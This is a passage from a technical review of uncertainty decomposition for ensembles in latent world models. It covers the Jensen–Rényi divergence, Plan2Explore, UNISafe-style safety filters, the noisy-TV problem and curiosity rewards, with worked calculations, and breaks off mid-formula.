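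The variance split and the mutual information can disagree, because the variance split compares only the members' means. Suppose one member predicts the tower will stay upright, while the other predicts it will fall left or right with equal probability. The mean lean is zero for both, so the variance of the means is zero. The mutual information, however, is one bit, because any outcome would reveal which member was right.

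### Gaussian members and the Jensen–Rényi divergence

In an ensemble for a latent world model, each member usually predicts a Gaussian over a vector of continuous numbers. The entropy of a single Gaussian has a simple formula, $\tfrac12\ln(2\pi e\sigma^2)$ in one dimension, so the noise term is easy to compute. The average forecast is a mixture of Gaussians, and its entropy is an integral containing the logarithm of a sum of exponentials, which has no exact formula. Random sampling can approximate the integral, but it is slow in a latent with many dimensions, and a safety filter needs the score for every step of its imagined rollouts.

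Seo and colleagues avoid the problem by changing the type of entropy. Rényi entropy is a family of measures,

$$
H_\alpha(p)=\frac{1}{1-\alpha}\ln\int p(x)^\alpha\,dx,
$$

which approaches the ordinary (Shannon) entropy as $\alpha$ approaches 1. At $\alpha=2$ it becomes $-\ln\int p(x)^2dx$. The square of a mixture is a sum of products of pairs of Gaussians, and the integral of each product has an exact formula. Putting $H_2$ into the entropy split gives the Jensen–Rényi divergence (JRD) of order 2, in a closed form that Seo and colleagues take from work by Wang and colleagues in 2009:

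$$
\mathrm{JRD}=-\ln\Big[\frac{1}{K^2}\sum_{i,j}D_{ij}\Big]+\frac1K\sum_i\ln D_{ii},
$$

$$
D_{ij}=\frac{1}{|\Sigma_i+\Sigma_j|^{1/2}}\exp\!\Big(-\tfrac12(\mu_i-\mu_j)^{\!\top}(\Sigma_i+\Sigma_j)^{-1}(\mu_i-\mu_j)\Big).
$$

Here $\mu_i$ is member $i$'s mean vector, $\Sigma_i$ is its covariance matrix and $D_{ij}$ measures how much two forecasts overlap.

For two members in one dimension with the same standard deviation $\sigma$ and means that differ by $\delta$, the formula reduces to

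$$
\mathrm{JRD}=\ln 2-\ln\!\big(1+e^{-\delta^2/(4\sigma^2)}\big).
$$

With a gap of $\delta=2$ and $\sigma=0.5$, the exponent is $-4$, the forecasts hardly overlap, and the JRD is about 0.675 nats. With the same gap and $\sigma=4$, the exponent is $-0.0625$, the forecasts almost coincide, and the JRD is about 0.031 nats. The variance of the means is 1 in both cases, but the JRD differs because it measures disagreement relative to noise. When the gap is small compared with the noise, the JRD is roughly $\delta^2/(8\sigma^2)$, which is the variance of the means divided by twice the noise variance.

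This makes sense for detecting unfamiliar actions. If each member had estimated the mean from its own $n$ noisy observations, a typical gap would be proportional to $\sigma/\sqrt n$. Dividing by $\sigma$ removes the noise level and leaves a number that depends only on the amount of data.

With two members of equal width, the JRD also cannot exceed $\ln 2\approx0.693$, so it cannot distinguish a large disagreement from an enormous one. When there are many dimensions, small differences in each are enough to bring it close to this limit. If the two means differ by a tenth of a standard deviation in each of 1,000 dimensions, the JRD is already 0.61.

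The order-2 JRD also differs from mutual information and can even be negative. Suppose two members predict the same mean, but one has a standard deviation of 0.5 and the other of 4. Their mutual information is positive because they disagree about the noise, but the formula gives about $-0.043$. A negative value does no harm in itself, since a filter only compares scores with a threshold. However, disagreement about the standard deviation can lower the score of an unfamiliar transition, and such effects accumulate over many dimensions.

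### The variance of means in Plan2Explore

Sekar, Rybkin and colleagues (2020), in *Planning to Explore via Self-Supervised World Models*, use a simpler score for the opposite purpose. Their agent, Plan2Explore, explores an environment without any reward and looks for actions whose results it cannot yet predict. Alongside an RSSM, it trains five small networks that take the current latent state and an action and predict the encoded form of the next image. Each member sees the data in a different order and minimises its squared error, which is equivalent to fitting a Gaussian whose variance stays at 1. The score is the variance of their predicted means,

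$$
D(s,a)=\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_k\big(\mu_k(s,a)-\bar\mu(s,a)\big)^2.
$$

Sekar and colleagues derive this score from mutual information. With a fixed variance, every member has the same entropy in every situation, so the noise term is a constant and they can drop it. That leaves the entropy of the mixture, which is greatest when the members' means are far apart. This entropy has no closed form, so they use the variance of the means instead.

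The fixed variance makes the members easy to train but prevents them from representing noise that differs between situations. Sekar and colleagues argue that the score still measures how much the agent can learn about the mean. In the example with $\delta=2$, however, Plan2Explore's score is the same in the quiet and noisy cases, while the JRD differs by a factor of more than 20.

Seo and colleagues compare this score with their own, call it "TotalUncertainty", and say that it mixes noise with ignorance. The name is misleading because, by the law of total variance, the variance of the means is exactly the ignorance term. Their criticism is still fair for finite data, since noise scatters the members' estimated means and this scatter shrinks only slowly as the data grows.

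### Attaching an ensemble to an RSSM

An obvious way to measure an RSSM's ignorance would be to train several RSSMs and compare their predictions. Seo and colleagues instead train a single RSSM, freeze it, and encode all the recorded trajectories into triples of latent state, action and next latent state. A separate ensemble then learns to predict the third item from the first two. It has ten members for their simulated car and five for the robot arm. Each member is a network with five fully connected layers that outputs a mean $\mu$ and a diagonal covariance $\Sigma$. For a recorded next state $z'$, it minimises

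$$
(\mu-z')^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(\mu-z')+\ln\det\Sigma.
$$

The first part penalises errors that are large compared with the predicted spread, and the second penalises a large spread. In one dimension, the best variance is the average squared error, so a member trained on enough slips will learn how much the outcome varies.

During a rollout, the RSSM predicts the next latent state and the ensemble scores the transition. The score has to depend on the action as well as the state, because the RSSM may predict an impossible jump that ends in an ordinary state.

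Seo and colleagues give several reasons for this arrangement:

- **Moving targets.** An RSSM learns its encoder and its dynamics together, so the latent state that the dynamics must predict keeps changing during training. Several dynamics models would have to follow this noisy target at once, which can make training unstable. Freezing the encoder keeps the target still and gives all members the same coordinates.
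- **The training objective.** An RSSM's dynamics learn by matching one distribution to another, while the standard recipe for ensembles assumes direct regression on a recorded target.
- **Unreliable widths.** A method that subtracts noise needs members that estimate noise well, and the RSSM's predicted distribution does not.
- **Cost.** World models are large and still growing. The small ensemble and the world model together need less than a tenth of a second per prediction on a standard desktop computer.

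Some earlier systems compromise by sharing one encoder among several transition networks and picking one of these networks at random at each training step. Seo and colleagues tried this with the simulated car, using the variance of the means as the score. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the shares of safe and unsafe states that the filter classifies correctly. The shared-encoder version reached 0.911, and 92.5 percent of its test drives stayed safe. The separate ensemble with the same score reached 0.930 and 93.8 percent, and with the JRD it reached 0.941 and 96.7 percent. Most of the improvement in accuracy came with the separate ensemble, while most of the improvement in safe driving came with the JRD. The differences are modest and come from one simple environment.

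Seo and colleagues acknowledge that the separate ensemble may not reflect the world model's own uncertainty. The ensemble's members can disagree about a transition that the RSSM predicts well, or agree on one that the RSSM gets wrong.

### Gaussian forecasts of categorical latents

For the simulated car, Seo and colleagues use an RSSM with a Gaussian latent. For the robot arm, they use 32 categorical variables with 32 classes each, encoded as 1,024 numbers. In each group of 32, the sampled class is 1 and all others are 0. The ensemble still predicts these numbers with Gaussians. Seo and colleagues note that the Gaussian assumption may fail when a transition has several distinct outcomes, but they do not measure how much this affects the score.

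For a single number, the effect is small. If a class is active with probability $p$, the best Gaussian has mean $p$ and variance $p(1-p)$. A 10 percent chance of a slip becomes a Gaussian with mean 0.1 and standard deviation 0.3, which puts nearly all its probability on values that never occur. The disagreement score can still change little. For two members that predict probabilities of 99 and 1 percent, the order-2 JRD is 0.673 when computed from the probabilities and 0.693 when computed from the fitted Gaussians.

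Correlations cause more trouble, because a diagonal covariance treats all the numbers as independent, while one physical event may change many of them at once. Suppose two members forecast a slip with probabilities of 45 and 55 percent. They hardly disagree, and the Gaussian formula gives a score of 0.005 for one number. If the slip changes fifty numbers at once, the formula counts fifty separate disagreements and the score rises to 0.22, even though the members still differ only slightly about one event. A noisy transition that affects a large part of the latent could therefore look unfamiliar.

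Classes that are almost never active cause a different problem. Dreamer mixes 1 percent of a uniform distribution into every categorical variable, so even an unused class has a probability of about 0.0003 and a standard deviation of about 0.018. If two members' means differ by 0.01 for that class, which could easily be a training error, the gap is more than half a standard deviation, and hundreds of such gaps add up.

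Sampling can also lower the JRD. The ensemble trains on latents sampled from the encoder, so its members include the encoder's randomness in their noise estimates. This widens their forecasts even when the real transition is deterministic, and wider forecasts lower the JRD for a given gap between means. Calibrating the threshold on recorded data can correct for a constant bias in either direction, but not for one that varies between transitions.

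### Does mutual information measure ignorance?

All these methods assume that disagreement between members is a good measure of ignorance. Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, accept the mathematics of the entropy split but argue that mutual information measures conflict between hypotheses rather than lack of knowledge.

Their main example is a learner that knows nothing about the probability $\theta$ of a slip and considers every value between 0 and 1 equally likely. Its ignorance should be as high as possible, but its mutual information is only 0.28 bits, and the split assigns the other 0.72 bits to noise. A learner that is sure $\theta$ is either 0 or 1, but does not know which, has the maximum of 1 bit, although it knows more about $\theta$. Small ensembles behave the same way. Five members that forecast a slip at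 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 percent have a mutual information of about 0.26 bits, compared with 0.92 for the two members that forecast 99 and 1 percent.

The measure also depends on where the candidate values lie. A learner that considers all values from 0.3 to 0.7 equally likely has a mutual information of 0.04 bits. For the range from 0.45 to 0.85, which is just as wide, the mutual information is 0.08 bits.

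Another objection is that the average entropy of the members is only a guess at the real noise, and the guess depends on what the learner believes. For a learner that knows nothing, the real noise could be anything from 0 to 1 bit, so 0.72 carries little information. Wimmer and colleagues also question whether noise and ignorance should add up to total uncertainty at all. If total uncertainty and ignorance are both at their maximum before learning begins, and both use the same scale, then subtracting ignorance from total uncertainty gives zero, even if the world is noisy. The difference would then be at best a lower bound on the noise.

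One study tested the split on image classifiers, including ensembles of ten networks. As the training set grew from 1 to 100 percent of the available images, the estimated noise fell in three of four cases, although the images were no less noisy. In another test, classifiers trained to tell upright rectangles from flat ones were given random polygons. The ensemble's estimate of ignorance rose, as it should, but so did its estimate of noise. With a different method, which fits a Gaussian to the weights of a single network, almost the whole increase was in estimated ignorance.

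Part of the answer to the first objection is that mutual information measures only how much the learner would learn from the next outcome. Someone who knows nothing about a coin's bias learns little from one toss (0.28 bits), while someone who knows that the coin has either two heads or two tails learns the bias completely (1 bit). On this reading both scores are correct, and the learner with the lower score needs more tosses.

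Caron, Hicks and Mavroudis (2025), in *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give theoretical support for using the measure in practice, though not in reply to this criticism. They show that an ensemble's mutual information equals the expected information gain about the model's parameters, and prove that the information gain from a new observation goes to zero as data accumulate if the learner's initial beliefs do not exclude the true dynamics. In a small regression problem with one much noisier region, total entropy rose sharply in that region, but mutual information stayed low because the model had plenty of data there.

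This is close to what a safety filter needs. Both unfamiliar pushes must score above the filter's threshold and the practised pull below it, but the filter does not have to rank the two pushes correctly. However, the proof applies to exact Bayesian learning, which an ensemble of five networks only roughly approximates. Charpentier and colleagues point out that there is no explicit evidence that the uncertainty estimates of such ensembles shrink as they should with more data.

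The polygon test raises a harder problem for a filter, because if members respond to an unfamiliar input by widening their forecasts, the split subtracts the extra width as noise. In the JRD example, widening the forecasts from 0.5 to 4 reduced the score from 0.675 to 0.031. The lower score is correct if the members learned the wider spread from data, but it hides their ignorance if the spread is a side effect of unfamiliarity.

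The noise estimate is therefore meaningful only where the ensemble has seen enough data. Other researchers are looking for measures with better properties. For example, *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty with Proper Scoring Rules* (2024) starts from scores that a forecaster can optimise only by giving honest probabilities.

### Do the two estimates come apart in practice?

Even a sound formula for splitting uncertainty is of little use if its noise and ignorance estimates always rise and fall together. In *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024) applied the entropy split to ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, using twelve methods that produce a range of forecasts, including ensembles. The rank correlation between the two estimates ranged from 0.78 to 0.99, where 1 means that both put the images in the same order. On CIFAR-10,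 a set of smaller images, it was at least 0.93 for eleven of the twelve methods.

Some correlation is unavoidable, because ambiguous photographs are rarer in ImageNet and a model has less data on them. Mucsányi and colleagues estimate that this accounts for a correlation of at most 0.45. They also found a correlation of only 0.15 between an ordinary classifier's uncertainty and an estimate based on how far an image's internal features lie from those of the training images. The high correlations therefore come from the splitting formulas rather than from the photographs. However, the distance-based method had an unfair advantage in recognising unfamiliar images, because its training included the same type and strength of image corruption as the test. It lost its lead when the strength changed.

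The correlations come from ordinary photographs, whereas a safety filter has to separate a noisy but familiar pull from an unfamiliar push, so they do not directly show that a filter would fail. Mucsányi and colleagues' test with corrupted images is closer to that task, and its results are also discouraging. The scores that best recognised the corrupted images were often not based on disagreement. The ensemble method that did best on this test performed only as well as a single ordinary classifier when it used the score from the entropy split.

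Classifiers tie the two estimates together, which is a better reason to expect different results in a world model. If every member is about 99 percent sure of a label, their entropies are low and they have little room to disagree. A Gaussian member outputs its mean and variance separately, so it can output a precise mean with a lot of noise. This argument is convincing for the car's Gaussian latent but weaker for the robot arm. When a Gaussian is fitted to a number that is always 0 or 1, the mean $p$ determines the variance $p(1-p)$, which ties the two estimates together again.

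## Why does disagreement keep firing in noisy environments?

An ensemble's disagreement should fade wherever its members have enough data, even in a noisy environment. But they need more data when there is more noise, and some features of latent world models can keep the disagreement from fading at all.

### The noisy TV

The problem first appeared in agents that explore out of curiosity. Such an agent earns a reward for reaching situations that its model predicts badly, and the simplest reward of this kind is the prediction error. If the next observation $x'$ is a single number with mean $m$ and variance $\sigma^2$, and the model predicts $f$, the average squared error is

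$$
\mathbb{E}\big[(x'-f)^2\big]=(m-f)^2+\sigma^2 .
$$

Training removes the first term but not the second. In a quiet corridor, $\sigma^2$ is close to zero, so the reward disappears once the model has learned the corridor, and the agent moves on. For a television showing static, the best prediction is an even grey, and every frame differs from it as much on the millionth viewing as on the first. The agent therefore gets more reward from the static than from any corridor it has learned, so it stays in front of the screen. Researchers call this the noisy-TV problem.

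Pathak, Gandhi and Gupta (2019), in *Self-Supervised Exploration via Disagreement*, list three sources of such noise: the observations (the television), the execution of an action (a wheel that slips) and the result of an action (a coin the agent flips). They also describe a case without real randomness, in which a robot arm plays with a bunch of keys. The robot can hardly predict where each key will land, so its prediction error stays high and it may never try another object.

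An earlier remedy was to predict only the image features that help infer the agent's actions. This filters out ordinary static, which is unrelated to those actions. The method fails if the agent holds the remote control, because its actions can then change the picture to another random one.

### Disagreement as a reward

Pathak and colleagues replaced the prediction error with ensemble disagreement. They trained five models to predict the next observation, each with different starting parameters and its own random resample of the recorded data (a *bootstrap* sample). The reward is the variance of the five predictions. In a noisy but familiar situation, all five should converge to the mean $m$, so the variance falls to zero even though each model's error stays above zero.

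They tested this on a small task built from MNIST, a collection of images of handwritten digits. The agent sees a 0 or a 1. A 0 always leads to another image of a 0, while a 1 leads to a random image of a digit from 2 to 9. After many transitions there is little left to learn about either, so a good reward should be about the same for both. At the end of training, prediction error still gave the 1s a higher reward, while disagreement had fallen to almost zero for both digits.

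Pathak and colleagues next tested agents in a simulated 3D maze with a reward at a fixed goal. In one version, the agent could press a button to make a new random image appear on a television on the wall. Agents that used disagreement and agents that used prediction error did about equally well without the television, but the agents that used disagreement reached the goal more often when it was present. The researchers report only task performance here, so the maze results don't establish whether disagreement about the television fell to zero.

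The third test used Atari games with "sticky" actions, in which the game repeats the previous action half the time instead of carrying out the new one. Disagreement again did better than earlier curiosity rewards. A version that measured disagreement with Monte Carlo dropout instead of separate models did worse, which suggests that dropout estimated the uncertainty poorly.

These results made disagreement a standard tool. Sekar and colleagues cite them when stating that the disagreement in Plan2Explore eventually reaches zero even in stochastic environments, but their own tests used simulated control tasks with little noise. The digit task is also easier in one respect than prediction in a latent world model, because its models predicted fixed features from an image classifier. In a latent world model, the features may change during training, and part of the state is a random sample.

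### How the noise sets the number of visits

That disagreement eventually reaches zero does not tell us how long it takes. If each member of an ensemble averages $n$ independent observations of its own, the members' means $\mu_k$ scatter with

$$
\operatorname{Var}(\mu_k)=\frac{\sigma^2}{n}.
$$

A filter that scores transitions by the variance of the means, with a threshold of 0.01, will treat a transition as familiar once $\sigma^2/n$ falls below 0.01. That takes more than 100 visits when the noise standard deviation is 1, and more than 900 when it is 3. Dividing the score by the noise variance leaves $1/n$, which depends only on the number of visits.

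| Standard deviation of the noise | Visits until $\operatorname{Var}(\mu_k)<0.01$ | Visits until $\operatorname{Var}(\mu_k)/\sigma^2<0.01$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | more than 1 | more than 100 |
| 1 | more than 100 | more than 100 |
| 3 | more than 900 | more than 100 |

The first row shows the opposite error. With the plain variance, a quiet transition counts as familiar after two visits, which may be too early. The JRD in effect divides the squared gap between the members' means by the noise variance. For two members, the squared gap averages $2\sigma^2/n$, so the approximation $\delta^2/(8\sigma^2)$ gives a JRD of about $1/(4n)$, whatever the noise.

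An exploring agent that always goes where the variance of the means is highest will keep $\sigma^2/n$ about equal everywhere, so it visits a transition with three times the noise standard deviation nine times as often. The extra visits delay the agent, but it does eventually leave the television. A safety filter that learns from a fixed set of recordings can't collect more data to lower the score. Suppose the recordings contain 480 straight pulls from the Jenga tower, and one number in the latent has a noise standard deviation of 3 after a pull. The score for that number is $9/480\approx0.019$, so a filter with a threshold of 0.01 blocks the pull every time until somebody records several hundred more.

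### Members that share their data

In practice, the members share observations. Bootstrapping comes close to giving each member its own, because averages of $n$ outcomes resampled from the same $n$ recorded ones have a variance of about $\sigma^2/n$. But the members in Plan2Explore and UNISafe all learn from the same recordings and differ only in their starting parameters and, in Plan2Explore at least, in the order in which they see the data. If each member computed the exact average of the same outcomes, they would agree perfectly after a single visit and all be wrong by about $\sigma/\sqrt n$. For such ensembles, $\sigma^2/n$ measures the shared estimate's squared error, while disagreement depends on how training turns the members' different starting points into different predictions.

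A robot also never visits exactly the same latent state twice, so a member has to learn about one transition from others nearby. Caron and colleagues give a rate for this. They model the dynamics with a Gaussian process, a statistical method that fits a smooth function and reports how uncertain it is at each point. If the inputs (state and action together) have $d$ dimensions and the true dynamics have smoothness $\beta$, which is roughly the number of times one can differentiate them, the information gain shrinks at the rate

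$$
n^{-1/(2+d/\beta)} .
$$

For $\beta=2$, a thousand times more data reduces this tenfold in two dimensions but by only 12 percent in 100 dimensions. The rate holds for the hardest functions of a given smoothness, and the latents in real recordings usually vary in far fewer directions than they have dimensions, so a world model should do better. Still, a latent with hundreds of dimensions can require a very large number of samples.

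### Learning rates that never fall

Training itself can leave a disagreement that no amount of data removes. Neural networks learn in small steps, each of which moves the prediction towards the latest examples. For a single number and one example at a time, a step with learning rate $\eta$ is

$$
\mu\leftarrow\mu+\eta\,(y-\mu),
$$

where $y$ is the observed outcome. Each new outcome pushes $\mu$ away from the mean a little, and the following steps pull it back. If $\eta$ stays constant, the two effects balance when

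$$
\operatorname{Var}(\mu)=\frac{\eta}{2-\eta}\,\sigma^2 .
$$

With $\eta=0.02$ this variance is $\sigma^2/99$, the same as that of an average of 99 outcomes. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1, the variance stays at 0.0101, just above the threshold in the example, after a thousand visits or a million. With a standard deviation of 3, it stays at 0.09. Members that see the data in different orders are pushed in different directions at any moment, so this variance appears as disagreement between them.

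This is a calculation for one number, not a measurement on a world model. Training on batches of $B$ independent outcomes divides the variance by $B$, and optimisers such as Adam change the result further by rescaling the steps. Lowering the learning rate towards zero at the end of training removes the effect, as does averaging each member's parameters over many steps. Both are easy when the recordings are complete, but harder for an agent that is still exploring, because it has to keep learning.

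### Targets that move

Plan2Explore trains its ensemble alongside the world model, so the ensemble's prediction targets change whenever the encoder changes. Seo and colleagues avoid this by freezing the encoder, but they do not measure how much disagreement changing targets cause, so the effects described here are deductions.

A member can follow a moving target only if its learning rate stays high, and a high learning rate sustains the disagreement from the previous calculation. The target's movement does not by itself make members disagree, since they make the same outdated prediction if they all lag by the same distance. Rare transitions add to the disagreement because one member may have trained on such a transition a moment ago and another much earlier, when the encoder still produced a different output.

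The encoder may also change the scale of the latent. If further training doubles all the numbers in it, the variance of the means becomes four times as large, although the model's ignorance is unchanged. Its absolute size means little in any case. Sekar and colleagues multiply it by 10,000 before using it as a reward because this improved performance in some environments. Dividing the variance of the means by the noise variance cancels a change of scale, since both grow by the same factor.

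### Targets that are random samples

An ensemble that learns from sampled latents, as UNISafe's does, also picks up the encoder's randomness. If the encoder's distribution has variance $\tau^2$, the scatter of the members' means becomes

$$
\operatorname{Var}(\mu_k)=\frac{\sigma^2+\tau^2}{n}.
$$

A block that moves the same way every time has $\sigma=0$, but if $\tau=1$, its transition needs as many visits as a transition with real noise of that size. With categorical latents, an encoder that gives a class 70 percent probability adds a variance of $0.7\times0.3=0.21$ to that class.

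This cause also follows from the set-up but has not been measured directly. How much it matters depends on how the training code samples from the encoder. If the code draws a new sample each time it reuses a recording, repeated training averages the encoder's noise away. If it draws one sample and stores it, the noise behaves just like noise in the environment. Training the members on the encoder's mean or class probabilities would avoid the problem. Plan2Explore largely avoids it because its members predict the encoder's image features, which involve no sampling.

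### Distinct outcomes under one Gaussian

Some transitions have a few separate outcomes with nothing in between. A tower that loses its balance may fall to the left or to the right. A single Gaussian has to cover both, so it counts the distance between them as noise. If the outcomes lie a distance $D$ apart and the first has probability $p$, the variance is

$$
\sigma^2=p(1-p)\,D^2 .
$$

For two equally likely outcomes that are 6 apart in the latent, $\sigma$ is 3, and the members again need more than 900 visits to bring the variance of their means below 0.01. A member that instead predicted the probability of a fall to the left would have much less to learn. The variance of that estimate is $0.25/n$, which drops below 0.01 after 25 visits however far apart the outcomes are. (The two thresholds measure different things, so the point is the factor $D^2$, not the exact numbers.)

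This result also comes from calculation rather than measurement. Dividing by the noise variance cancels the factor $D^2$ for members that learn their own variance, but it does not help in Plan2Explore, where the variance is fixed.

### Is the variance of the means epistemic or total?

The $\sigma^2/n$ formula also helps settle what to call the variance of the means. Plan2Explore treats it as epistemic uncertainty, while UNISafe calls it "TotalUncertainty". Seo and colleagues even group it with a score for aleatoric uncertainty when they discuss their results.

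After 900 visits to a transition whose noise has a standard deviation of 3, the total variance of the forecast is about 9.01. The score includes only the variance of the means, which is 0.01, so Plan2Explore's name for it is more accurate. For the same number of visits, though, the score is still larger where the noise is larger.

Sekar and colleagues are not quite right, however, that the score measures the information gain about the mean when the noise differs between situations. If the forecasts are Gaussian and the noise variance is known, the information that one more observation gives about the mean is

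$$
I=\tfrac12\ln\!\Big(1+\frac{\operatorname{Var}(\mu_k)}{\sigma^2}\Big).
$$

Two transitions can have means with the same variance, 0.01, but noise standard deviations of 0.1 and 3. Another visit yields about 0.35 nats of information about the mean of the first transition but only about 0.0006 nats about the second, because a single outcome with that much noise barely reduces uncertainty about the mean. Plan2Explore gives both transitions the same reward. Its score ranks transitions by information gain only if the noise is the same everywhere.

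### An information-gain signal that does not fade

Some evidence that seems to count against disagreement comes from a different kind of signal. Mantiuk, Zhou and Wu (2025), in *From Curiosity to Competence*, studied how several curiosity rewards work in grid worlds, which are small maps of square cells. One of their agents uses the third generation of Dreamer and learns from images. Its "information gain" reward is the KL divergence from the posterior to the prior after each step,

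$$
R=\mathrm{KL}\big[\,q(z'\mid z,a,x')\,\|\,p(z'\mid z,a)\,\big].
$$

This reward comes from a single world model and measures how much the new image changed the model's belief about the current state, not how much the model learned about the environment. For a fair coin, the divergence between the model's beliefs before and after seeing the result is one bit on every toss, however many tosses the model has seen. Like the prediction error, the reward can therefore stay high when the model has nothing left to learn.

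Mantiuk and colleagues first trained their Dreamer agents without a task in four kinds of environment, with or without harmful objects and with fixed or randomly changing layouts. They then tested the agents on new layouts with a goal to reach. Agents trained on information gain did well in the deterministic environments and poorly in the stochastic ones. They struggled most in the harmless stochastic environment, where walls moved at random. During training there, they saw a great variety of images but rarely reached the goal, because they stayed near the starting corner, where the walls kept producing surprises.

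A reward called empowerment worked better in the stochastic environments. It measures how strongly the agent's choice of action determines the next state, so a wall that moves at random adds nothing to it. In deterministic environments, however, it kept agents in a small area where they had full control. Adding or multiplying the two rewards generally did at least as well as either alone.

Mantiuk and colleagues conclude that, in practice, information gain often fails to separate environment noise from model ignorance. For the Dreamer agent, the formula is enough to explain this failure, and the experiment provides no evidence about ensembles.

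Their simpler agent is more relevant. It has no neural network and counts how often each action in each cell led to each result. Its reward is how much it expects one more observation to change its predictions, and this reward does shrink as the agent gathers data. Over 10,000 steps, this agent discovered more of the map than the others, but it kept returning to slippery ice, where its movements were random, and often slid into lava and died.

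A short calculation suggests why. For a transition with $k$ possible results and $n$ previous visits, the expected change is roughly $(k-1)/(2n^2)$ nats. With one possible result this is zero, and this agent nearly learns such a transition in a single visit because it gives its counts much more weight than its initial guess. With four possible results, the expected change is still about 0.015 nats after ten visits. The ice therefore remains the most rewarding place on the map long after the agent has learned the ordinary floor, even though the reward there is shrinking toward zero. This slow decline can cause trouble when every extra visit carries a risk.

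### Noise that differs from place to place

Caron and colleagues tested an ensemble in Mountain Car, a standard exercise in which a car with a weak engine has to swing back and forth to climb out of a valley. They added random disturbances to the car's motion. In one version the disturbances had the same size everywhere, and in the other they were larger at high speed and near the bottom of the valley. They trained the ensemble to predict the dynamics while the car acted at random, and after every 64 steps they recorded three candidate rewards: the prediction error, the entropy of the averaged forecast, and the expected information gain, which here is the mutual information from the entropy split.

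The information gain fell towards zero along almost the same curve in both versions, while the prediction error and the entropy levelled off well above zero. The entropy also stayed higher in the version with varying noise, although the ensemble had the same amount of data in both. The proof that information gain vanishes assumes noise of constant size, so this experiment adds evidence for the case where the noise varies.

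Agents then used these signals to explore, with 1,000 steps to get up the hill and 20 runs for each setting. They planned with the ensemble, simulating ten possible futures of 100 steps each.

| Reward for exploration | Solved, constant noise | Solved, varying noise |
|---|---|---|
| Expected information gain | 17 of 20 | 18 of 20 |
| Entropy of the forecast | 10 of 20 | 8 of 20 |

Information gain has a clear advantage in both columns. With constant noise, entropy should in theory rank situations in nearly the same order as information gain, and Caron and colleagues suggest that errors in the estimated entropy explain the difference. A good signal was not enough without planning. With constant noise, agents that received the same rewards but did not plan ahead earned the lowest possible return with either signal. An agent that acted at random also failed, even with 10,000 steps.

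The comparison shows that removing the noise term helps, since entropy includes it and information gain does not. It does not show how much dividing by the noise helps, because Caron and colleagues did not test the variance of the means as a third signal. Mountain Car is also an easy test for an ensemble. The ensemble receives the car's position and speed directly, so there is no encoder that changes during training and it does not have to predict sampled latents.

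## What other methods isolate the part that learning can reduce?

An ensemble needs several networks, and their disagreement can take many visits to fade in a noisy environment. Researchers have therefore looked for other ways, besides the dropout layers of the VRKN, to separate what a model can still learn from what it can't. They built most of these methods for exploring agents, which compute their curiosity reward after acting and keep learning throughout. A safety filter has a harder job because it has to score an action before the robot takes it, usually with a world model whose training has ended.

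### Predicting the noise and subtracting it

Plain prediction error keeps an agent in front of a noisy TV because it includes the noise variance $\sigma^2$. Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues (2021), in *Escaping Stochastic Traps with Aleatoric Mapping Agents*, estimate the noise and subtract it. The idea comes from a theory about acetylcholine, a chemical messenger that may signal expected uncertainty in the brain. Their aleatoric mapping agent (AMA) has one network with two outputs, the mean $f$ of the next observation and a variance $v$. For a single number $x'$, the network minimises

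$$
\frac{(x'-f)^2}{2v}+\frac{\lambda}{2}\ln v ,
$$

and the agent's curiosity reward is

$$
R=(x'-f)^2-\eta\,v ,
$$

averaged over all the numbers in the observation.

The loss is lowest when $v$ equals the average squared error divided by $\lambda$. If $\lambda$ and $\eta$ are both 1, the average reward therefore falls to zero for television static as well as for a familiar corridor. In a grid world, Mavor-Parker and colleagues instead set $\lambda$ to 0.1, which makes $v$ settle at ten times the average squared error, and replaced negative rewards with zero. For two video games, they set $\eta$ to 2 and kept the negative rewards. A noisy transition that the model has fully learned then has an average reward of $-\sigma^2$, so the agent has a reason to avoid the television.

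In the grid world of four or six rooms, one otherwise useless action filled about half of the agent's view with random values. An agent rewarded for plain prediction error visited far fewer places when this action was available, while the AMA was almost unaffected. In Super Mario and Space Invaders, a similar action replaced the game image with a random photograph, and the AMA did better than three other curiosity rewards. Two of those, including random network distillation (RND), did better when the photographs were absent. RND rewards an agent for errors in predicting the output of a fixed, randomly initialised network.

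Later tests were less favourable. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (Hou, An and Du, 2025) repeated Pathak and colleagues' test with handwritten digits. The AMA's rewards for the two digits took about 400 training steps to reach zero, and differed until then. In a version of Mountain Car where some actions replaced the car's observation with random numbers, the AMA covered 13 percent of the possible states, compared with 33 percent without the noise. That 33 percent was the lowest coverage of the seven methods in the noise-free test.

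One likely reason is that $v$ fits all remaining error, including error from ignorance. Suppose the predicted mean is off by 2 and the noise variance is 1. The average squared error is 5, so the loss pushes $v$ towards 5 and the reward towards zero, although the model could still remove four fifths of the error by correcting its mean. The reward therefore signals ignorance only while $v$ is still below the average squared error. Mavor-Parker and colleagues acknowledge that the subtraction is not guaranteed to be clean, and that the variance may be unreliable for unfamiliar data.

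The score also requires the real observation $x'$. If a sample from the model's own forecast replaces it, the average squared error is exactly $v$, so with $\eta=1$ the average score is zero for every action, practised or not.

A frozen model could still use the score as an alarm after each real step, but subtracting the predicted variance cancels the noise only on average. In the Jenga example, where a block slips in one pull out of ten, a good model predicts a mean of 0.1 and a variance of 0.09. A clean pull then scores $0.01-0.09=-0.08$, and a slip scores $0.81-0.09=0.72$. These scores average to zero, but a slip would still set off the alarm even if the model had seen hundreds of them.

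### Explaining the outcome in hindsight

*Curiosity in Hindsight* (Jarrett, Tallec and colleagues, 2023) avoids estimating the noise by testing a model's understanding by how well it reconstructs an outcome once it has a description of the chance event. The paper's example is a bet on a hidden roll of a die. Someone bets on six and loses. Nobody could have predicted the loss, but anyone who knows the rules can work out afterwards that the die showed one to five, which makes the loss certain. Someone who does not know the rules cannot explain the result even afterwards.

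Any random transition can be written as a fixed function $x'=f(x,a,z)$ of the state $x$, the action $a$ and a random variable $z$ that is independent of both. One network, the generator, infers $z$ from the whole transition, including the outcome. A second, the reconstructor, then has to reproduce the outcome from $x$, $a$ and $z$. The reward averages two terms over outcomes and draws of $z$:

$$
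R(x,a)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\frac1\lambda\,\big\|x'-f(x,a,z)\big\|^2+\ln\frac{p(z\mid x,a)}{p(z)}\Big].
$$

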